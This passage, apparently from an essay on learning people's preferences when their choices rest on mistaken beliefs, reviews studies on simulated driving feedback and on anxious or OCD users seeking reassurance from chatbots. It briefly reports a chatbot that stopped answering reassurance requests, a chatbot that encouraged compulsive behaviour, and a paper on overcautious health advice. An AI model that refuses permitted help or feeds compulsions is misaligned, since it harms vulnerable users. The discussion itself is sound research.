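One experiment tested the idea with simulated people and a robot on a small grid with dangerous cliffs. When the robot never moved at random, training on the choices of someone who knew this gave an average score of 7.92, while training on the choices of someone who thought it moved at random half the time gave only 3.47. When the robot did move at random half the time, accurate beliefs scored −7.36 and overconfidence scored −8.45. Excessive doubt did more damage than excessive confidence in these two cases, though another grid could give a different result. But when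 the robot moved at random a tenth of the time, assuming perfect control scored 3.11, higher than the 1.47 for accurate beliefs.

The researchers then asked real people to compare clips of simulated driving. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that left less room for error. After excluding people who failed quality checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analyzed the answers of 46 people per group.

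People who had watched the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had watched the car drive well (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

The crash video seems to have changed what people believed about the car. When asked which skills the car should learn, people who had seen the crash gave answers that an AI model rated as less positive about the car's safety. But the video could also have made crashes seem worse, which would lead to the same cautious choices. Asking people how likely a crash was and how bad it would be could have helped separate the two explanations.

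Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people clips of how the system really behaves before asking for their preferences. They warn that developers could use the same technique to manipulate people, for example by hiding the system's failures. The clips should therefore be a representative sample of the system's current behavior.

### When anxious people ask chatbots for reassurance

Chatbot users also reveal their preferences by coming back and asking again, but this can be misleading when the user is anxious. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, a case report, describes reassurance seeking as a habit that brings short-term relief but reinforces distress over time. A chatbot is always available to answer the same question again, whereas friends get tired of it.

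*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) examines 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have distressing, unwanted thoughts and feel driven to do things that relieve the distress, such as checking or asking for reassurance. In 31 of the posts, people described using AI in this way, by asking chatbots to confirm that a fear was untrue, confessing things to them or having them make decisions. One person's friends seemed to think the person had improved, but the person was now taking the questions to ChatGPT.

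Many of these people wanted to stop, so a system that counted every return visit as a sign of satisfaction would learn to give them more of what they wished they could give up. But others found reassurance from AI useful, and one said it always helped to end a spiral of worry. A system can't tell these two kinds of user apart by the number of visits alone.

One poster reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering requests for reassurance, while another said that a chatbot had encouraged compulsive behavior. Barkhuff found the posts by searching for terms such as "ChatGPT" and was the only person who analyzed them, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* reports that students who depend more on chatbots tend to be more anxious, but a survey at one point in time can't show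 which came first.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots more systematically. They had an AI model play users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, including OCD and insecure attachment, and one of six aims, including getting reassurance. Each of the 810 conversations lasted up to ten turns. A second AI model scored how concerning the chatbot's behavior was, from 1 to 10.

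The scores were lowest for users with OCD and users seeking reassurance, and much higher for users with psychosis or mania. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Concern rose as conversations went on, though more gradually for users with OCD than for those with mania or psychosis. Conversations with OCD users were also more worrying when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky.

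These results are encouraging, but they don't show that reassurance is harmless. A kind, accurate answer looks fine in a ten-turn conversation, and the harm may come when someone asks the same question every day for months. The scores are also uncertain. When 27 clinicians rated some of the exchanges, their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the AI model's and at only 0.41 with one another's. The nine chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

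Refusing to reassure anyone would cause other problems. *Position* (2025), a paper about overcautious health advice from chatbots, accepts that people with anxiety or OCD should avoid using chatbots for reassurance. But it argues that many will do so anyway, because the habit is hard to break and some don't know they have a disorder or can't get therapy. Advice that exaggerates a risk out of caution could also give someone like A a new false belief.

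None of these studies tested whether a chatbot can tell a user's beliefs from their values. Researchers could test this by adapting Weilnhammer and colleagues' method to simulate A, B and C, with beliefs and values that the researchers know exactly. All three would ask for a route without dogs. The researchers could check whether the chatbot asked a question that would tell them apart, and whether it gave each one suitable help.

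### What a system could do instead

The simplest response is to ask about beliefs and outcomes separately. A route planner could ask how likely the person thinks a bite is, how many detours they would take to avoid one bite, and whether they would still go around a dog that couldn't bite. Answers given in a calm moment may be inaccurate, but the system would still learn more from them than from observing another year of detours.

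A system can also offer accurate information, such as bite statistics, before it learns from a choice, so that the choice is less likely to rest on a false belief. But someone with OCD may ask for the same statistics repeatedly, until they become another form of reassurance, and other people would rather not know. It therefore seems best to offer the information once, let the person decline, and not treat a refusal as evidence of either a distorted belief or a real value.

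Until it has more evidence, the system should keep several explanations open. Suppose it assigns A and B equal probability. Planning a detour loses 1 unit either way. The direct route loses 0.02 units if the person is A and 2 if the person is B, for an average of 1.01. The two routes are almost equally good, so more data on detours would barely help the system choose. But if it could tell A from B, it could send A past the dog and B around it, for an average loss of 0.51. That would save an average of almost half a unit per walk, which would soon make up for the inconvenience of a few questions.

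The system needs to be more certain when the possible harm is greater. If B would lose 10,000 units from a bite instead of 2,000, the system would have to be more than 90 percent sure that the person was A for the direct route to be the better choice.

Neither error is likely to correct itself. With a learning rate of 0.1, A would need only seven uneventful walks past the dog to stop taking the detour. A system that always avoids the dog prevents those walks and then counts each new detour as more evidence that A wants one.

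If the system instead sends B past the dog, its record will look excellent because bites are rare, even though B would be better off taking the detour. With C, the mistake happens on every walk, but the system will detect it only if it asks C how the walk felt.

Letting the person decide avoids the worst of both errors, provided the system treats following a choice and learning from it as separate steps. The system can plan the detour A asks for today without recording that A hates bites. It can also mention that such dogs rarely bite and offer a direct route whenever A wants to try one. A will still take some unnecessary detours but will have a way to overcome the fear. B and C can decline the offer and keep their detours. If the system overrode them, they would lose both the detours and the choice, and would risk a serious bite, which can't be undone.

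Respecting each request is harder when the person also wants to stop asking, as many people in Barkhuff's study did. Barkhuff suggests chatbots could decline to answer repeated questions or pause conversations that have gone on for hours. If these limits applied to everyone, they would also frustrate people with a good reason to ask again, such as a change in symptoms. A chatbot could instead let users set their own limit in advance, such as one answer per worry per day, and let them tell the chatbot when something new has happened.
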